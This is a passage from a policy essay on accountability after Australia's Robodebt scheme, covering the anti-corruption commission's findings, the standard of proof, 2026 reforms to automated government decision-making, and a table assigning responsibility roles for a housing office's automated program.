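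That reasoning is fair to Morrison, but it shows how little protection a series of signatures can provide. Suppose six people sign a proposal, and anyone who checks it has an even chance of noticing that it is unlawful. If all six check independently, the chance that everyone misses the problem is 1 in 64. If only the first checks and the others rely on him, it is 1 in 2.

The commission made no criminal referral against Withnell or Wilson because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It can compel witnesses to answer, but prosecutors cannot use key admissions obtained this way against those witnesses. The commission needed to reach its own findings only on the balance of probabilities, though it applied that test with the extra care that Australian law requires for grave allegations.

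### Failed accountability or a proper standard of proof

*NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, a commentary in Monash University's Monash Lens, argues that the outcome shows accountability failed. It says the two officials are unlikely to face more than damage to their reputations. It also argues that ministers can avoid responsibility by pointing out that nobody advised them, and that senior officials on fixed-term contracts have reason not to give unwelcome advice.

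The opposing view is that a finding of corruption needs proof of dishonesty, however much harm a scheme did. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of serious maladministration, but held that maladministration is often not corruption. Justice Murphy had taken a similar view when he approved the 2021 settlement, before the Royal Commission had heard any evidence. He called the scheme a massive failure of public administration and thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he distinguished this from proving that they knew it was unlawful. He generally preferred a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation.

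The standard of proof seems right for the anti-corruption commission's question. Lowering it would brand people corrupt for being busy, badly advised or wrong about the law. The commission also distinguished Morrison's personal honesty from a minister's duty to answer to parliament for the department. Ministers have that duty whether or not they are at fault, so clearing Morrison of dishonesty did not settle whether he had met it.

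The critics are right that a gap remains, because the commission held two people at fault for misleading colleagues or the Ombudsman but nobody for the unlawful design. It suspected that Withnell may have believed the automated averaging was no different in principle from the old practice. This is close to Thompson's problem, since several officials contributed to an unlawful scheme they honestly thought was lawful. A corruption inquiry has no grounds for a finding against them. Voters removed the government in 2022, but an election is a poor way to judge one Cabinet paper.

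The commission thought competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme from going ahead in 2015, at least without new legislation. It favoured attaching a formal written legal opinion to any such proposal. Social Services already had legal advice, so attaching the opinion matters more than obtaining it. A minister who receives an adverse opinion with the Cabinet paper cannot later claim to have been unaware of it.

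### Australia's unfinished reforms

The government says it has changed how departments prepare budget proposals and respond to the Ombudsman. It has been slower to regulate automation. The Royal Commission recommended that the government "consider" a consistent legal framework, with clear routes to review, plain-language explanations and algorithms open to expert scrutiny. It also recommended considering a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper, found that 46 statutes already authorised automated decisions, with inconsistent safeguards.

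In July 2026 the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* again listed a framework that the Attorney-General is to develop for federal agencies. Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out that this renewed a commitment to a recommendation the Royal Commission had made three years earlier. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially inform, according to The Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026).

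Parliament has continued to consider new uses of automated decisions. Weisenberger reported in *Robodebt encore?* (August 2026) that the disability support bill had passed a vote that dozens of politicians missed. In aged care, people had requested 834 internal reviews of an assessment tool's results by July. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the government has since offered a way to correct the tool's results, but only those that are "clearly incorrect".

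Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would provide for human oversight and review rights, and require agencies to assess risks before automating, tell people about automated decisions, and explain those decisions. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Australian legislation, the bill would also set up a public register and have the Ombudsman audit systems. To avoid a repeat of 2017, the Ombudsman would need to see original documents, including the instructions given to lawyers.

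The site records no stage for the bill after the day it was introduced. On 5 November the bill was still before the House of Representatives, and the government had announced no date for its own draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report from Australia. Carney, who ruled against averaging when he was a tribunal member, thinks the reforms so far have restored ways to correct individual decisions but do much less about faults that affect everyone. He tests the reforms against a hypothetical future scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. The courts stopped Robodebt on a point of law, so they might not stop a scheme that was lawful but inaccurate.

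### Naming the roles before launch

The housing office can record who is responsible for each of the four questions, and which forum that person answers to, before its program goes live and without waiting for legislation. Each person needs a deputy and must hand the role over in writing when they leave, because the official who approved a rule may be gone by the time someone discovers the fault.

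An agency can name an outside investigator and keep the records that investigator will need: who proposed each rule, who checked it, what the lawyer advised and who decided to go ahead. It cannot name the person at fault before a wrong decision has happened, and trying to would only produce a scapegoat.

| Question | Named role | Answers to | To settle before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must correct the decision? | Reviewing official for one case; system owner for all cases of the same kind; named analyst at the tax authority for the matching rule | Head of the housing office, and the tribunal on appeal | Power to replace decisions and suspend the program; deadline for the analyst |
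| Who pays? | Head of the housing office, who then recovers what he can from the tax authority or supplier | Courts and public auditors | Budget for compensation; shares between the authorities; cap on the supplier's liability |
| Who explains it in public? | Minister for the law and the decision to automate; head of the housing office for how the program works | Parliament | Written legal opinion attached to the proposal; yearly figures on errors and reversals |
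| Who is at fault? | Ombudsman or another outside investigator, who finds out afterwards | Parliament, with courts deciding on any penalty | Access to documents and logs; a signed record of who approved what, and on whose advice |
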